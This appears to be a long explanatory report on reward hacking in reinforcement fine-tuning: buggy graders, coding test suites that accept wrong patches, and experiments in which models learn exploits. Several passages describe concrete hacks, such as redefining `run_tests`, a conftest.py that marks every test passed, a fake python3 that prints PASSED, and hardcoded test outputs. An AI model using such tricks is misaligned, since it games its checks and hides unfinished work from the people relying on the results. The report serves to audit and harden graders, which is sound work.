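The buggy grader for code runs only tests the model can see, so a program can store the expected results and return them. It also counts printed text as a result, so a program that prints "3" passes a test that expects the function to return 3. It has no time limit, so an endless loop can stall it.

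Ray ran the comparison ten times, each with a different seed (a number that fixes the random choices so that anyone can repeat the run). Each seed selected a different set of answers from a larger pool, and both graders scored that set.

| Task | Wrong answers per run | Right answers per run | False-positive rate, buggy grader | False-positive rate, strict grader |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Math | 120 | 80 | 0.832 | 0 |
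| JSON tool calls | 500 | 0 | 0.869 | 0 |
| Code | 100 | 0 | 0.557 | 0 |

The experiment shows that short, plausible mistakes in a grader let through whole families of wrong answers, and that a test run on a laptop can find those mistakes. It doesn't show that a typical JSON grader accepts 87 percent of a model's wrong answers, because Ray chose the alterations to match the planted bugs and wrote the strict graders to catch them.

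The table also has no right answers for tool calls or code, so a grader that returned 0 for everything would have matched Ray's strict graders on those tasks. The published rates are somewhat more reassuring for math. The buggy grader accepted about 100 of the 120 wrong answers, and the exploit-candidate rate of 0.498 is also about 100 of 200 answers. The strict math grader therefore rejected almost none of the right answers that the buggy one accepted.

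Ray did include right answers in a smaller test of 20 programs for four tasks in the style of HumanEval, a public programming benchmark. Both graders accepted the four right programs. The buggy grader also accepted all 16 wrong ones, while the strict grader rejected them all.

### Which fixes removed the most false positives

Ray also added the checks one at a time and counted the wrong answers that still passed:

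| Task | Check added | Wrong answers still accepted |
|---|---|---|
| Math | None (takes the first number) | 100 of 120 |
| | Requires a marked final answer | 28 |
| | Rejects contradictory final answers | 28 |
| | Requires a nearly exact number | 0 |
| JSON | None (checks that fields exist) | 437 of 500 |
| | Tool name | 374 |
| | Values of the arguments | 187 |
| | No extra fields | 124 |
| | No duplicate fields | 62 |
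| | Nothing but the JSON object | 0 |
| Code | None (accepts printed text) | 55 of 100 |
| | Exact return value | 26 |
| | Hidden tests | 0 |
| | Function name | 0 |
| | Time limit | 0 |

Requiring a marked final answer removed 72 of the 100 false positives in math. In JSON, checking the argument values removed 187 false positives, three times as many as any other check. For code, the first two checks removed all the false positives.

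These counts depend heavily on the mix of test answers. Ray lists eight kinds of alteration for tool calls, and the JSON counts mostly fall by 62 or 63 at a time, which is about an eighth of 500. The check on argument values probably removed 187 because it catches three of the eight kinds. A model might make one kind of mistake far more often than the others, and then a different check would matter most.

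The order of the checks also affects the results. The function-name check seems to do nothing only because programs with the wrong function name had already failed the earlier tests. A customer who dropped every check that showed no effect in such a table could remove a needed backup.

### How quickly a search finds a bug

Ray then tested whether a simple search could find the bugs using only the rewards, the only feedback a model gets in training. The search drew from a fixed pool of answer templates. Within two attempts, it found a wrong answer that earned a reward in 94 of 100 math trials and 98 of 100 JSON trials. Within four attempts, it found one in every trial. It found none with the strict graders.

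These numbers mostly follow from the false-positive rates. If 87 percent of the templates are wrong answers that the JSON grader accepts, the chance of missing twice is 0.13², or just under 2 percent, which matches the two failures in 100. A language model would need many more tries, because most of its answers are real attempts at the task rather than answers designed to fool the grader, but a training run with thousands of rollouts provides them.

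In another experiment, Ray imitated the basic idea of RFT without a language model by giving each template a probability and raising it whenever the template earned a reward. With the buggy math grader, the average reward reached 0.972, but only 0.169 of the answers were correct by the strict grader's standard. With the strict grader, both figures were 0.906. The method can only choose among the templates Ray supplied, so the experiment doesn't show how often a real model would discover these bugs or how they would affect it.

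Ray also altered the successful exploits and tried them again. After one round, the buggy graders accepted every altered answer and the strict graders rejected every one. This result is less striking than it sounds because the procedure keeps only answers that the buggy grader had already accepted. Still, rewording an exploit didn't stop it from working, so blocking one exact phrase is a poor fix.

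### Testing libraries that people already use

Tests with planted bugs don't show whether published graders have similar bugs, so Ray gave 100 math answers to math-verify, an open-source Hugging Face library that many developers use to compare mathematical answers. It accepted all 40 right answers and 10 of the 60 wrong ones.

Whether those ten are errors is debatable. In each, the right number appeared in a sentence, but the model hadn't marked it as its final answer. Ray counts these answers as wrong because the strict grader's rules require a mark. If a customer's prompt doesn't ask for one, accepting such an answer may be correct.

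A grader built on SymPy, a library for symbolic mathematics, accepted all 40 right answers and none of the 60 wrong ones. But it could read only 76 of the 100 answers, compared with 90 for math-verify. Ray also tried jsonschema on 80 wrong tool calls. It accepted none, but it couldn't read any of them either (its coverage was 0), so the test doesn't show how well it would judge a call it could read.

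In *Where the Verifier Fails*, Xin (2026) tested a grader that accepts an answer if it differs from the reference by no more than 0.01 percent. That tolerance reaches 1 when the reference is 10,000, so the grader rejected every off-by-one answer below 10,000 and wrongly accepted every one from 10,000 up. An invoice grader with the same rule would accept a total that was 5 dollars off on a bill of 50,000 dollars. Tests that use only small numbers would miss this error, so the test cases should include the largest values in the customer's data.

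### Right answers that strict graders reject

Xin's main experiment looked for the opposite error, the rejection of correct answers. Xin took 4,990 reference answers and rewrote them in ways that don't change their meaning, for example by adding a space. The rewritten answers must still be correct, so every rejection is a false negative and nobody has to label the answers by hand. Software testers call this metamorphic testing. Running four graders on these answers and some deliberately wrong ones produced 307,420 verdicts.

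| Grader | Right answers accepted | Answers that got a verdict |
|---|---|---|
| Text normalizer from DeepSeek-Math | 95.2% | 100% |
| Three-step grader using SymPy | 87.3% | 87.3% |
| math-verify, default setting | 79.9% | 100% |
| math-verify, plain expressions only | 53.8% | 100% |

Ray's 40 right answers did not reveal that math-verify could reject so many correct answers. Xin covered far more forms of answer. Under the default setting, whitespace and punctuation caused 93.0 percent of the wrongful rejections. For example, the library could accept an expression but reject it with a period added. Removing final periods and line breaks before the comparison would take a line or two of code.

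The SymPy grader accepted every right answer it judged, but it crashed or timed out on the rest. If a service records crashes as 0, the customer would see the same rewards as if the grader had rejected those answers. However, a grader that rejects right answers needs better comparison rules, while one that crashes on them needs to be able to parse more formats.

These percentages aren't error rates for a real training run, because models don't produce all the rewritten forms equally often and 2,000 of the reference answers were synthetic. Without the synthetic answers, acceptance ranged from 57.5 to 88.3 percent.

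In *From Accuracy to Robustness*, Huang, Zeng and colleagues (2025) tested three widely used rule-based math graders on models' answers to four sets of problems. They used GPT-4o to decide which answers were right, and 1,000 of its decisions closely matched human judgments. More than 99 percent of the answers that the graders accepted were right, but the graders rejected 14 percent of right answers on average. The rate was 22 percent on the hardest set and more than 40 percent on general science questions.

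The rejections also became more common with stronger models. Huang and colleagues explain that stronger models solve harder problems, whose answers are more complicated and can take more forms. A grader could therefore get worse during a successful training run even if its code doesn't change.

In *TinyV*, Xu, Li and colleagues (2025) report a larger figure, based on 226,000 answers that a grader called Prime Verifier had rejected. Two language models agreed that 38.5 percent of them were right, and a manual check of 200 of these found one mistake. The 38.5 percent is a share of rejected answers, not a false-negative rate. If a grader correctly accepts 900 of 1,000 answers and rejects the other 100, 38 of them wrongly, its false-negative rate is 38/938, or about 4 percent.

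The most common causes were words in the answer or the reference, formatting, and differences in notation, such as an interval written as an inequality. Prime Verifier is widely used through verl, an open-source training library. AWS offers its Nova customers a ready-made math grader from verl called `prime_math`, according to AWS's *Running evaluations and interpreting results*. This grader is probably Prime Verifier or closely related to it, so a customer who picks it should test it as carefully as they would their own code.

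False negatives also waste training data. In an experiment by Xu and colleagues, Prime Verifier marked every answer wrong on about 50 percent of the tasks early in training, while the language models did so on only 35 percent. The model being trained therefore learned nothing from about 15 percent of the tasks, even though it had solved each of them at least once.

One remedy is to have a language model recheck every answer that the rules reject. When Huang and colleagues did this, the trained model's average score on six math benchmarks rose from 55.0 to 57.3 percent, and training took 25.7 percent longer. Since the second grader checks only rejected answers, it can only change a 0 to a 1, which may remove a false negative or add a false positive. Some of the language models that Huang and colleagues tried as graders were easy to fool.

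Gupta and Joshi cite one comparison of two graders on 500 math problems. A rule-based grader had a false-negative rate of 10.4 percent and no false positives, which gives a *J* of about 0.90. A model judge had 16.2 percent false negatives and 33.6 percent false positives, for a *J* of 0.50. On tasks with short, definite answers, a somewhat strict rule-based grader seems better, as long as the customer fixes the obvious formatting problems.

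Anyone who hardens a grader should also check that it still accepts right answers. *Scalable Weak-to-Strong Verifier Hardening for Agent Environments* (2026) includes this check in an automated process where one model looks for exploits and another writes fixes. Before accepting a fix, the process replays legitimate solutions and asks a fresh solver that knows nothing about the grader to attempt the task. A customer can do something similar by keeping a file of right answers in as many formats as possible and running the grader on it after every change.

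### What services and libraries provide

Customers can run unit tests through OpenAI's `run` endpoint, and Microsoft's *Run a grader* describes the same call on Microsoft's service. Each call scores one answer, so the eight calendar tests would need eight calls. The customer's script would have to compare the scores with the expected ones.

The script should also check OpenAI's crash flag, `python_grader_runtime_error`. Otherwise, the loose calendar grader's crash on an empty answer would look like the expected score of 0.

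Fireworks AI comes closest to Ray's advice. Its *Evaluators* tells customers to write good and bad examples by hand, run the grader on them, and fix any wrong scores before training. In the company's math tutorial, the grader is a script for pytest, the standard Python testing tool. Customers first run the script on their own computers, then use it to register the grader for training. The sample code for error handling is less helpful because it returns 0 for every kind of error, as AWS's does.

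AWS recommends trying a Lambda function on test events (sample inputs that the customer writes) and then on a small dataset. For code and math tasks, it suggests including zero, negative numbers and empty inputs. On the same page, AWS describes an average score of 0.8 or more as "Excellent" and the model as ready for deployment, though it tells customers to set their own thresholds. With the loose calendar grader, any model that filled in three fields would score 0.8 or more.

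Open-source libraries offer similar tools. Eval Protocol lets developers test a grader on sample data and preview the results before deploying it to a service such as Fireworks. Reward Protocol includes a ready-made grader that compares tool calls with a reference. Prime Intellect lets developers rescore saved runs. A customer could use this for differential testing by applying a corrected grader to old answers and reading those whose scores changed.

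For tasks with longer solutions, *Quality Assurance*, a guide from the AI evaluation group METR, recommends submitting an invalid solution, a partly correct one and the best one available, and checking that each gets the expected score. *Harness or Model?* (2026), a comparison of coding agents, required every grader to pass the reference solution, fail the unsolved starting code and give the same result when grading was repeated. The first full round of grading still produced 85 errors because a disk was full. The researchers later regraded 114 suspect results and got no errors.

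The first of these requirements would also have caught the bug in AWS's Nova Forge run, where the correctness scorer gave every program the same value. A test before training would have shown that a correct program scored no better than a broken one.

With most of these tools, the customer still has to think of the wrong answers, but the model is also a good source of them. AWS lets customers run their grader on a model's answers before training starts, and reading the answers that earned full marks could reveal false positives that no template covered. Gupta and Joshi recommend measuring both error rates on the model's own answers at the start and end of training.

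## An audit of coding tasks whose tests accept wrong fixes

A company that wants to train a model to fix bugs in its software can usually use the project's existing test suite as a grader. Together AI, a cloud company, describes a coding agent trained this way. After the agent edited a project's code, the training program ran the project's tests and rewarded the agent only if every test passed.

Developers write public test suites to check the work of people who are trying to solve the problem. *Auditing Reward Hackability in Code RL Training Environments* (Rajan, 2026) measured how often these suites accept a wrong fix. Rajan published the audit in June and had revised it twice by November, partly because some of the supposedly wrong fixes turned out to be right.

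### Three patches for one bug

Rajan started with SWE-bench Verified, a public benchmark of 500 bug reports from 12 open-source Python projects. Each task gives the model a bug report and the project's code from before the fix. The tests come from the developers' fix, which also serves as the reference solution.

One task concerns a bug in Django, a library for building websites. Django mishandled `memoryview`, a Python type that gives access to raw bytes, when a site tried to send binary data from a database to a browser. The reference solution converts the value with `bytes(value)`. The project's test puts the word "memoryview" into a `memoryview` and checks that the same word comes back.

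Rajan asked Claude Sonnet 4, a model from 2025, to write wrong patches that would pass the tests. Three of its patches for this bug passed. In simplified form, they were:

```python
return b"memoryview"                                  # patch A
return bytes(value).decode("utf-8").encode("utf-8")   # patch B
return value.tobytes()                                # patch C
```

Only the first column of results below shows what the project's test can see:

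| Patch | The word "memoryview" | Other text | Binary data that isn't text |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | Correct | Wrong | Wrong |
| B | Correct | Correct | Crashes |
| C | Correct | Correct | Correct |

Patch A returns the test's expected answer for any input. Patch B looks like an honest attempt, but it crashes on the kind of data the bug report was about. Patch C does exactly what the reference does, so Sonnet 4 had failed to write a wrong patch in that case. An auditor who looked only at the test results would have counted this correct fix as a hack.

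### Comparing each patch with the reference

Rajan therefore checks every patch in two stages. First, the project's tests run in a container, an isolated copy of the project with everything it needs. If the patch passes, Rajan compares it with the reference solution. A text comparison removes exact copies. For the remaining patches, a model writes probe inputs and labels which ones the bug report describes, and a script runs the patch and the reference on all of them. A task is hackable if at least one passing patch gives a different output from the reference on any probe input.

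In the first attack, 25 patches passed. Five had the same changed lines as the reference, two more behaved the same on every probe, and the other 18 differed. On three of the 14 tasks that Rajan had originally called hackable, the only passing patches were copies of the reference.

The newer Claude Sonnet 5.5 also returned reference solutions when Rajan repeated the attack without showing it the reference. They made up 28 of its 91 passing patches, or 31 percent. Sometimes the shortest way to pass the tests is to fix the bug, and the model may also remember the fix from its training data. OpenAI's *Why SWE-bench Verified no longer measures frontier coding capabilities* (2026) shows GPT-5.2 reproducing the reference for one Django task and Claude Opus 4.5 recalling the deleted lines and a comment from an Astropy task. Sonnet 4 had returned the reference on both tasks in Rajan's first attack.

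Failing to detect such copies would inflate the hackability rate, and anyone who then tried to block the "exploits" would be writing tests that reject the correct answer.

### Why the rate depends on the attacker

Rajan attacked the same 49 tasks with both models, and the results also depend on what counts as a hack:

| Attacker | What counts as a hack | Hackable tasks |
|---|---|---|
| Sonnet 4 | Any patch that passes | 28.6% |
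| Sonnet 4 | Behaves differently from the reference | 22.4% |
| Sonnet 4 | A person who read the patch called it a hack | 16.3% |
| Sonnet 4 | Behaves differently on a case in the bug report | 8.2% |
| Sonnet 5.5, not shown the reference | Behaves differently from the reference | 32.0% |
| Sonnet 5.5, shown 30 lines of the reference | Behaves differently from the reference | 57.8% |

Every row used the same tests. A hackability rate counts the tasks on which a particular attacker found a loophole, so it is a lower bound on the number that have one. It also rises with more attempts. The last two figures appear to be averages over three runs. With part of the reference in view, Sonnet 5.5 hacked 28 of the 49 tasks in its first run and 35 in at least one of the three.

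These rates don't predict what would happen in an RFT job, where the model doesn't see the reference and usually nobody has told it to cheat, but it gets many more attempts. The 49 tasks also come from only two of the 12 projects, Django and Astropy, so another project's tests could be much better or worse.

Rajan's first version also gave evidence that weak tests raise models' scores. Across the published results of 134 models, success rates were 14.1 percentage points higher on the flagged tasks than on other tasks of similar difficulty. In the revision, Rajan flagged tasks at random and got a gap that large 8 percent of the time. Removing the three mistaken flags reduced the original gap to 7.6 points. Sonnet 5.5's flags gave a gap of 28.6 points, which random flags almost never matched. But most of that gap seems to arise because the flagged tasks are easy to pass by any means, so this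 kind of correlation can't replace checking the patches.

### Wrong fixes in real training data

Rajan examined rollouts from SWE-smith to find wrong fixes that the tests had already accepted, not just ones an attacker could get past them. SWE-smith is a public collection of tasks made by planting bugs in open-source Python projects. Its developers used 5,016 of these rollouts to train a model called SWE-agent-LM-32B. The model learned by imitating the rollouts rather than through RFT, but as in RFT, the tests determined which attempts counted as successes.

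Of 873 rewarded rollouts, 19.4 percent behaved differently from the reference on a case that the bug report describes. After a closer review, Rajan counted 6.9 percent, or 60 rollouts, as wrong fixes. The second figure is much lower because a fix can differ from the reference and still be correct. For example, if a report asks for an error on bad input, two good programmers might choose different error messages.

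One of the wrong fixes involved an OAuth endpoint, the part of a web service that lets people log in through an account they hold elsewhere. The patch left the endpoint without its security checks but still earned the reward. The tests evidently never sent a request that those checks should have refused. A company that trained on such rollouts would be rewarding login code that works for legitimate users but also lets in people it shouldn't.

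Rajan later checked the remaining SWE-smith rollouts with a cheaper model and found 264 more wrong fixes, bringing the total to 324, or about 6.5 percent of the 5,016. The rate was lower in NVIDIA's Open-SWE-Traces, released in October 2026, where nine of the 384 rewarded rollouts that Rajan could assess were wrong (2.3 percent). One of the nine was supposed to fix a function that draws a random sample from a stream of items, but on the bug report's example, the patched function still returned the first items in their original order.

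Two others came from tasks whose tests covered only unrelated changes that the developers had bundled with the bug fix, so a patch could get full marks without fixing the bug. A customer who builds training tasks automatically from a project's history could easily make the same mistake, because developers often fix several things at once.

Together AI's agent trained on a different collection, R2E-Gym. Rajan flagged four of the 16 usable R2E-Gym tasks but hadn't stored the patches, and later had to judge them from the attacker's descriptions. On one of the four tasks, every passing patch appears to have been equivalent to the reference patch.

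### Repairs that reject the right answer

The obvious repair is to add a test that the wrong patch fails. Rajan had a model write such tests for 11 tasks with low quality scores, eight of which were actually hackable. A useful test must also pass on the reference, and both conditions are easy to check by running it.

In the first check, 65 of the 105 generated tests that ran to a clear result (61.9 percent) failed on the correct solution. One test was written as if Django's `escape()` function turns HTML codes back into ordinary characters, when it does the reverse. Another passed the same argument to a function twice, which always crashes in Python. In an all-or-nothing grader, such a test would give the correct fix a score of 0.

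Rajan had first relied on a model judge to read each new test and decide whether it would block the exploit. Running the tests showed how unreliable this was. Over four versions of the procedure, the judge said 92 times that a test would block its exploit. Rajan could settle 61 of these cases by execution:

| Result on the reference | Result on the wrong patch | Effect of the test | Cases |
|---|---|---|---|
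| Passes | Fails | Blocks the exploit | 31 |
| Fails | Not relevant | Rejects correct work | 14 |
| Passes | Passes | Changes nothing | 16 |

The judge was right about half the time. Rajan thinks it worked out what a test was meant to check but missed that the test wouldn't run or that its expectation was wrong. Running every test on the reference first removed the 14 tests that reject correct work. It couldn't remove the 16 tests that the wrong patch also passes, because finding those requires running them on that patch.

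The original repair procedure had no such checks. Its judge reported that seven of the eight hackable tasks were fixed, but execution confirmed only one. With the reference check, the judge reported five fixes and execution confirmed two.

Two bugs in Rajan's own code added to these problems. The repair program looked up exploits by their position in a results file, but a later run had replaced that file, so 19 of the 20 exploits that the new tests targeted in three of the four procedures weren't the ones Rajan had verified. The script that rechecked the repairs also applied the pieces of a patch that fit, dropped the rest and ran the tests anyway. Neither bug produced an error message. Audit programs can fail silently, just as graders can, which is a good reason to stop whenever a patch doesn't apply in full.

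Later repairs succeeded much more often. For 290 of the 324 wrong fixes in the SWE-smith data, Rajan obtained a test that passes on the reference and fails on the wrong fix. Sonnet 4 had written the earlier tests, while newer models wrote these. Rajan counted a repair only after running it.

Even these tests could reject a correct fix that differs from the reference, because neither condition involves a second correct solution. SWE-ABS, a method for adding tests to SWE-bench Verified, had this problem. According to *Patch correctness in automated program repair* (2026), the SWE-ABS developers inspected all 500 tasks before their main evaluation and found 53 whose new tests depended on particular behavior of the reference. They revised or removed those tests.

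Rajan paid $6.04 in model fees for the first attack on 50 tasks, between $2.13 and $5.57 for each repair run, and $2.51 for the NVIDIA audit. These figures exclude Rajan's time and the cost of the computers that ran the tests.

### How much the verdicts depend on models

A person read the passing patches from the first attack, but nobody read the 179 differing patches that Sonnet 5.5 wrote. Models alone decided which fixes in the training data were wrong. These models and the ones that wrote the attacks, probe inputs and new tests are all Claude models, so they may share blind spots. In the Django example, a model's labels don't mark patch B's crash as a case from the bug report, but the written assessment of the patch does.

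In *TestJack*, Yao, Wang and colleagues (2026) audited 4,487 passing solutions from five coding benchmarks. For each solution, a model looked for requirements in the task description that the solution might violate and wrote tests for them. Yao and colleagues kept only tests that the reference solution passed. When a solution failed a test, a second model checked that the description asked for what the test enforced. They rejected 34.4 percent of the solutions overall and 7.6 percent of those on SWE-bench Verified.

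They rejected 43.5 percent of passing solutions on DeepSWE, a benchmark whose developers wrote their own tasks and tests. Rajan also audited passing solutions to DeepSWE and confirmed only 0.9 percent as wrong. In that audit, 542 of the 1,344 passing patches (40 percent) behaved differently from the reference on a requirement that the task states. Two model reviewers both called 47 of these wrong, and a stricter review confirmed 12. The two audits covered different models and solutions, but they may have found differences at similar rates, and the main disagreement may be over which ones count as errors.

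Rajan calls the lower figure a minimum, which seems fair, since the strict review left 15 of the 47 cases undecided. The true rate could lie almost anywhere between the two figures. Having engineers who know the software read a random sample of the differences would narrow the range more than having another model review them.

### OpenAI's audits found the opposite error

OpenAI's February 2026 audit of SWE-bench Verified used human reviewers, and most of the faults they found were tests that rejected correct work. OpenAI selected 138 tasks that its o3 model didn't solve consistently in 64 attempts. At least six software engineers reviewed each task, and they found serious problems in 59.4 percent of them. In 35.5 percent of the tasks, the tests required a particular implementation, and in 18.8 percent they checked for features that weren't in the description. One test imported a function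 named `get_annotation`, which wasn't in the bug report, so a correct fix with any other function name failed.

These percentages don't contradict Rajan's, because OpenAI selected tasks that a strong model often failed, and a task with unfairly strict tests is much more likely to be in that group than one with weak tests. Even if every other task in the benchmark were sound, about 16 percent of the 500 would be faulty. *Do Androids Dream of Breaking the Game?* (Wang, Li and colleagues, 2026) cites the result as evidence that wrong solutions could pass, but OpenAI found that correct solutions could fail.

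OpenAI recommended SWE-Bench Pro, a newer benchmark with longer tasks, as a replacement. It withdrew the recommendation in July, after its *Separating signal from noise in coding evaluations* estimated that about 30 percent of the 731 public tasks were broken. In that analysis, OpenAI also looked for weak tests. Five engineers reviewed each suspicious task, and weak tests were their most common complaint in 9.4 percent of the benchmark's tasks. A parallel review by AI agents and a researcher put the figure at 4.1 percent.

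Dan, Da and colleagues (2026), in *SWE-Bench Pro V2*, then repaired or removed 480 of the 731 tasks. Twenty-three engineers spent 404 hours on the tasks an initial audit had flagged. Their main rule was to correct the task description and leave the tests alone. If the tests checked something missing from the description, the engineers added it to the description. A second engineer, who had seen neither the original task nor the reference, then had to solve the task from the new text and pass the tests.

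This is a good way to stop tests from rejecting correct work, but it does little about tests that accept wrong fixes. The engineers dropped 33 tasks with insufficient tests and improved the tests for one. Rajan then had Sonnet 5.5 look for hacks on 100 of the 642 remaining tasks, and it found them on 23, sometimes only after seeing the tests. One patch was supposed to rewrite database queries in general, but it was just a table of the 16 queries in the tests. Another was supposed to make a security option reject untrusted arguments, but it rejected only the two in the tests. For another 35 tasks, Rajan couldn't determine whether a passing patch was correct.

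### When the agent can change the test results

Rajan's patches mostly exploit gaps in what the tests check, but an agent that can create files may not need such gaps. Wang and colleagues built BenchJack, a program that uses a coding agent to look for flaws in benchmarks. Its exploit for SWE-bench Verified was just a nine-line file called `conftest.py`. The testing tool pytest automatically loads any file with that name, and this one changed every result to "passed". The benchmark restores its own test files before grading but leaves new files in place.

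BenchJack found 219 flaws in ten benchmarks and got near-perfect scores on nine of them without solving a single task. When Wang and colleagues ran it again on versions patched against its earlier exploits, it found new ones, and the share of hackable tasks had fallen by more than half on only four benchmarks. Three rounds of attack and repair brought the share below 10 percent on those four. The other benchmarks, including SWE-bench Verified, had weaker designs, such as running the agent and the grader in the same environment.

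In *Hardening Agent Benchmarks with Adversarial Hacker-Fixer Loops*, Zhong, Segal and colleagues (2026) studied 1,968 tasks in which an agent works through a computer's command line. They told three leading models to cheat but didn't show them the graders. The models succeeded on 323 tasks, or 16 percent. One task was to set up a virtual display that supports three screen sizes. An agent replaced the program that reports screen sizes with a script that printed the three expected ones. A model judge decided which successes were hacks, and Zhong and colleagues found no mistakes when they checked 49 of the hacked environments by hand.

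They then automated the repairs with a loop like the one described earlier, in which a hacker model attacks the grader, a fixer blocks the attack and a solver checks that legitimate solutions still pass. On KernelBench, the benchmark for GPU code, the success rate of previously published exploits fell from 62 percent to 0. On Terminal-Bench, whose tasks vary much more, it fell only from 50 to 39 percent.

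To save time on KernelBench, Zhong and colleagues replaced the solver with the reference solution. The fixer then banned a PyTorch function that legitimate solutions may use to load their own C++ code, and the check missed the problem because the reference didn't use that function. A follow-up, *Scalable Weak-to-Strong Verifier Hardening for Agent Environments*, reports that attacks by stronger models were much less successful against graders hardened by the weaker GPT-5.6-Luna, even when the attackers could read the grader's code.

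### Checking a private test suite

A company with its own test suite could combine these methods before training:

1. Check that the reference solution passes the tests and the unchanged code fails them.
2. Ask a strong model to write patches that pass without fixing the bug, first without and then with access to the tests. Keep every patch, and record which model wrote it, how many attempts it had and what it saw.
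3. Compare each passing patch with the reference, first as text and then on probe inputs, and discard the copies.
4. Have an engineer who knows the software read the remaining patches, starting with those that behave differently on a case in the bug report.
5. For each real hack, write a test that passes on the reference and fails on the hack. Count a crashed or skipped test as a failure. Then try the test on a correct solution written by someone who hasn't seen the reference.
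6. During training, copy the agent's patch into a fresh container, restore the test files and settings, and run the tests there.

Dan and colleagues show why the last step needs a fresh container. Under the original SWE-Bench Pro setup, an agent could replace the `python3` program with a script that printed "PASSED" and get full marks without changing any source code. A fresh container wouldn't include the fake program, but it also wouldn't stop a file like BenchJack's `conftest.py` if the patch included it, so the company also has to limit which files a patch may add or change.

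It also helps to have a strong model attempt the tasks honestly and to read its failed attempts. Dan and colleagues found 39 suspicious tasks this way that a review of the files alone had missed, because the problems became visible only when a reasonable solution failed. *Who Guards the Benchmarks?* (2026) describes BenchGuard, a cheaper first pass in which a model checks for contradictions between the instructions, reference solution, grading script and environment, and an expert makes the decision.

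The attacking model is less likely to remember the fixes in a private project than in a public benchmark, and the company's engineers can settle what the software is supposed to do. Their time will probably be the main expense. Rajan's first attack cost 12 cents per task, so attacking 500 tasks at that rate would cost about $60 in model fees. If a fifth of the tasks looked suspicious and each took two hours to review, roughly the average for Dan and colleagues, the engineers would need 200 hours. Dropping many of those tasks from the training set would be cheaper than repairing their tests.

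## What a faulty reward does during training, and how to catch it there

Rajan's audit showed that test suites accept wrong fixes, but it did not show how training on those suites affects a model. Rajan called for a direct comparison of two identical models, one trained on weak tests and the other on better tests. Zhang (2026), in *When the Reward Suite Is Leaky*, ran that comparison and found that the weak tests did surprisingly little harm. In other experiments, a model came to exploit a single loophole in most of its answers.

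### The same model trained on weak and strong tests

Zhang used MBPP, a public set of basic Python problems with about three tests each, and MBPP+, a project that generated about 105 more tests per problem. Zhang trained Qwen2.5-Coder-1.5B-Instruct, a small open-weight model, with GRPO on 250 of the problems for 400 steps. Five runs used the original tests as the grader and five used the generated tests, with the same problems, settings and random seeds.

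Each trained model then attempted 292 new problems, and generated tests scored all the answers. Zhang decided in advance that a loss of less than 1.5 percentage points would count as small.

During training, the original tests accepted about 59 percent of the answers and the generated tests about 50 percent, a difference of 8.37 points. But on the new problems, the models trained on the generated tests were only 0.20 points ahead, with an upper bound of 0.75 at 95 percent confidence. A customer comparing the two reward curves would have thought the model trained on the weaker, original tests was much better, when it was about equal or slightly worse.

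The result is less reassuring given how little the models learned. Training raised their scores by 2.3 to 2.9 points on new MBPP problems and by less than 2 points on the other new problems, so a loss of 0.75 points would be about a third of the gain.

### What the extra reward paid for

About 15 percent of the answers rewarded under the original tests failed the generated tests. Zhang checked all 2,821 of these failed answers against written rules and confirmed that 47.57 percent contained wrong code. In most of the other cases, the generated tests had rejected acceptable code, used inputs that the problem didn't allow, or expected a different convention. Some programs had run out of time or memory.

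The share of wrong code was 68.84 percent under the first version of the rules and fell as Zhang found more faults in the generated tests. A customer who blamed the model for every disagreement between two test suites would have counted about twice as many mistakes as the model made.

Zhang also predicted which problems would produce the most false positives. Before training, the model answered each of the 250 problems 16 times. For each problem, Zhang calculated what share of the answers accepted by the original tests failed the generated ones. The rank correlation between this share and the share of false positives during training was 0.80, where 1 would mean that both put the problems in the same order.

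The check flagged 77 problems. During training, 45.9 percent of the rewarded answers on those problems were false positives, compared with 2.1 percent on the other 173. Two other small models gave correlations of 0.81 and 0.70. About half of all false positives came from 18 problems, so a customer could start by repairing or dropping those.

The check is less reliable on hard problems. For one problem, only one of 16 answers passed the original tests. That answer also passed the generated tests, so the problem looked clean, but during training more than half of its rewarded answers were false positives.

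### Why these errors didn't spread

False positives made up 14.5 percent of rewarded answers in the first quarter of training and 15.2 percent in the last, a difference too small to count as growth. Zhang argues that the rate held steady because training selected errors the model already made and didn't teach it new ones. Results from the untrained models support this, since 9 of 11 recurring errors were at least as common among their false positives as among those of the trained models. No single wrong program became dominant either. On the problem with the most confirmed errors, all 55 wrong programs were different.

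GRPO partly explains this. When a group contains both correct answers and false positives, they get the same reward and therefore the same advantage, so the update doesn't favor the wrong ones. The update reinforces only errors when every rewarded answer in the group is wrong, which happened in 11.9 percent of the groups with any reward.

How often each problem repeats probably matters too. Zhang's figures imply about 6,400 rollouts per run, so each problem came up only about three times, compared with at least 385 times for each function in Predibase's kernel training. Training has few chances to reinforce a wrong program that fits one MBPP problem, and that program gets no reward on the others.

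Zhang then trained the two other models for 800 steps and again found no growth. This is good evidence of no growth in deepseek-coder-1.3b, but for Llama-3.2-1B the test would have missed a rise of four points about 63 percent of the time. All of these models are small and the problems are short, and Zhang doesn't extend the conclusion to larger models or longer tasks.

### One trick that works on every task

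A testbed from late 2025 had a different kind of bug. Its developers trained Qwen3-4B on problems from LeetCode, a site where programmers practice for job interviews. The grader called a function named `run_tests`, and the prompt mentioned that name. If the model's answer defined its own `run_tests`, the grader ran that version instead, so adding these two lines to any program earned full marks:

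```python
def run_tests():
    pass
```

The untrained model tried to do this in only 0.09 percent of its answers, or about once every four steps at 256 answers per step. Even so, the models learned to hack in every run within about 80 to 100 steps. After 200 steps, they hacked 79 percent of the test problems.

False positives were common from the start in Zhang's runs and stayed at the same level, while here one that was almost absent at first became dominant. The most likely reason is that the same two lines work on every LeetCode problem, so each reward raises their probability on all problems, whereas each of Zhang's wrong programs fits only one.

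A similar shortcut appeared in logic puzzles. In *LLMs Gaming Verifiers*, Helff, Delfosse and colleagues (2026) trained a 7B model on descriptions of eastbound and westbound trains. The model had to state a rule, such as "a train goes east if it has a red car". The grader checked only whether the answer sorted the given trains correctly, so a list of the eastbound trains by name also passed.

To detect such lists, Helff and colleagues retested each answer on the same puzzle with the trains renamed, where a real rule still works but a list of names fails. The grader's score and the score on the renamed puzzles rose together for about 250 steps. The grader's score then kept rising while the other leveled off, and by step 500 they were about 3.5 points apart on a scale of 10. In a second run that used the renamed puzzles as the grader, the gap stayed near zero. Helff and colleagues ran each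 version only once, but the difference between the two runs is large.

Customers could adapt this check to any task where a change of names or numbers shouldn't affect the method.

### Ability, length of training and chance

A model is more likely to learn a hack if it can find the hack but can't yet do the task. Helff and colleagues also tested finished models on 1,000 puzzles each. GPT-5 gave 4 answers that worked only with the original names, while the much weaker GPT-5 nano gave 368. Of the 498 shortcuts they sorted by difficulty across all the models, 458 came from the harder half of the puzzles. On a hard puzzle, the list may be the only answer the model can find that gets any reward.

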